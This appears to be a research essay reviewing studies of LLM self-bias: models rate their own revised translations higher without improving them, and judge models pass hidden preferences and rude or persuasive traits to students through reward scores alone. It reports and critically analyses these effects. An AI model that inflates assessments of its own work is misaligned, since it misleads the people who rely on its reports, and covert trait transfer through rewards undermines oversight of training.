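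In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own work without further training. Six models translated texts, wrote passages that included given concepts, and solved maths problems. The researchers define self-bias as the score a model gives its output minus the score the output deserves.

A human rater checked 50 Yoruba-to-English translations, scored on a scale from −25 to 0, before and after ten rounds of revision. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, but the translations did not measurably improve. In one case, the text described four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes, and GPT-4's translation described four rats that had developed it. The mistake remained after two revisions, but GPT-4 had raised its score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0.

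The procedure explains part of this increase. A model kept a revision only if its own score for the text went up, so self-bias had to grow if the real quality stayed the same.

Another of their experiments has the same problem. Three models each wrote several translations of a sentence and picked the one it scored highest, as a model might when choosing examples for its own training. The table shows the self-bias of the chosen translations. Even an unbiased judge would produce such a pattern. The last column gives the expected result for a judge whose errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points, when all the translations are equally good.

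| Translations to choose from | DeepSeek MoE | Mixtral | Llama 2 7B | Unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 | 8.8 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 10.3 |

The unbiased judge overrates its choice because the translation with the highest score is usually one it happened to overrate. The increase down each column is therefore weak evidence of growing self-preference. The first row is harder to explain by chance, since the models overrated even a single translation. However, they might have overrated other models' translations just as much.

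Vagueness could make this problem worse even for a judge with no self-preference. In the example, the overrating is proportional to the size of the judge's errors, so a criterion vague enough to double those errors would double the overrating. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, and their criteria were fairly specific. In their experiments, self-bias also grew when the criterion was whether a text contained all of about 30 given concepts, which a program can check.

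The paper's best evidence of real self-preference comes from a smaller experiment. GPT-4 and Gemini at first underrated translations by a separate translation system, but overrated them after rewriting them in their own words. The rewriting had made the translations worse, so the models may have failed to detect the drop in quality. Having another model do the rewriting would have helped to distinguish this from a preference for their own style.

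Outside feedback helped. When a separate system that could see a correct translation pointed out the errors, the models' translations improved over successive rounds.

### Does a judge's bias reach the model it trains?

Xu and colleagues expect training on self-selected answers to increase self-bias further, but they didn't train any models. Kim and Choi (2026) did train models in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, although they studied a different kind of bias. Their two small student models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that the researchers had given a favourite animal. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and the researchers used GRPO to train the student on these scores.

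The student received no text from the judge, but its preference could still shift. In 17 of 46 valid versions of the experiment, a student whose judge favoured one animal, such as sloths, favoured that animal more than a student whose judge favoured another, such as lemurs. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no such transfer when the judge came from the other model family. They also found that judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers could pass those traits on to the student's answers.

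These results show that a judge's scores alone can pass on a bias, and that a judge built on the same model as the student may do so more easily. We can only infer that a judge's preference for its own writing style would spread the same way. The experiment couldn't detect this because it compared two judges built on the same model, so any preference they shared for the student's text would cancel out. The judges also had no rubric, so the experiment didn't test the effect of vagueness.

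Gunjal and colleagues provide a rough comparison of vague and specific standards when the judge is related to the model being trained. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with several judges, including the closely related Qwen 7B Instruct. When the judges gave each answer only an overall score, training with Qwen 7B Instruct produced the weakest student. Adding rubrics helped with every judge, but most with Qwen 7B Instruct, raising the student's score by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1.

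We would expect this result if a vague standard let the judge reward a related model's habits and a rubric prevented it. But Qwen 7B Instruct was also one of the smaller judges, and rubrics generally help small judges more. In a separate test where judges weren't assessing a related model's work, rubrics improved agreement with human preferences most when the judges were small.
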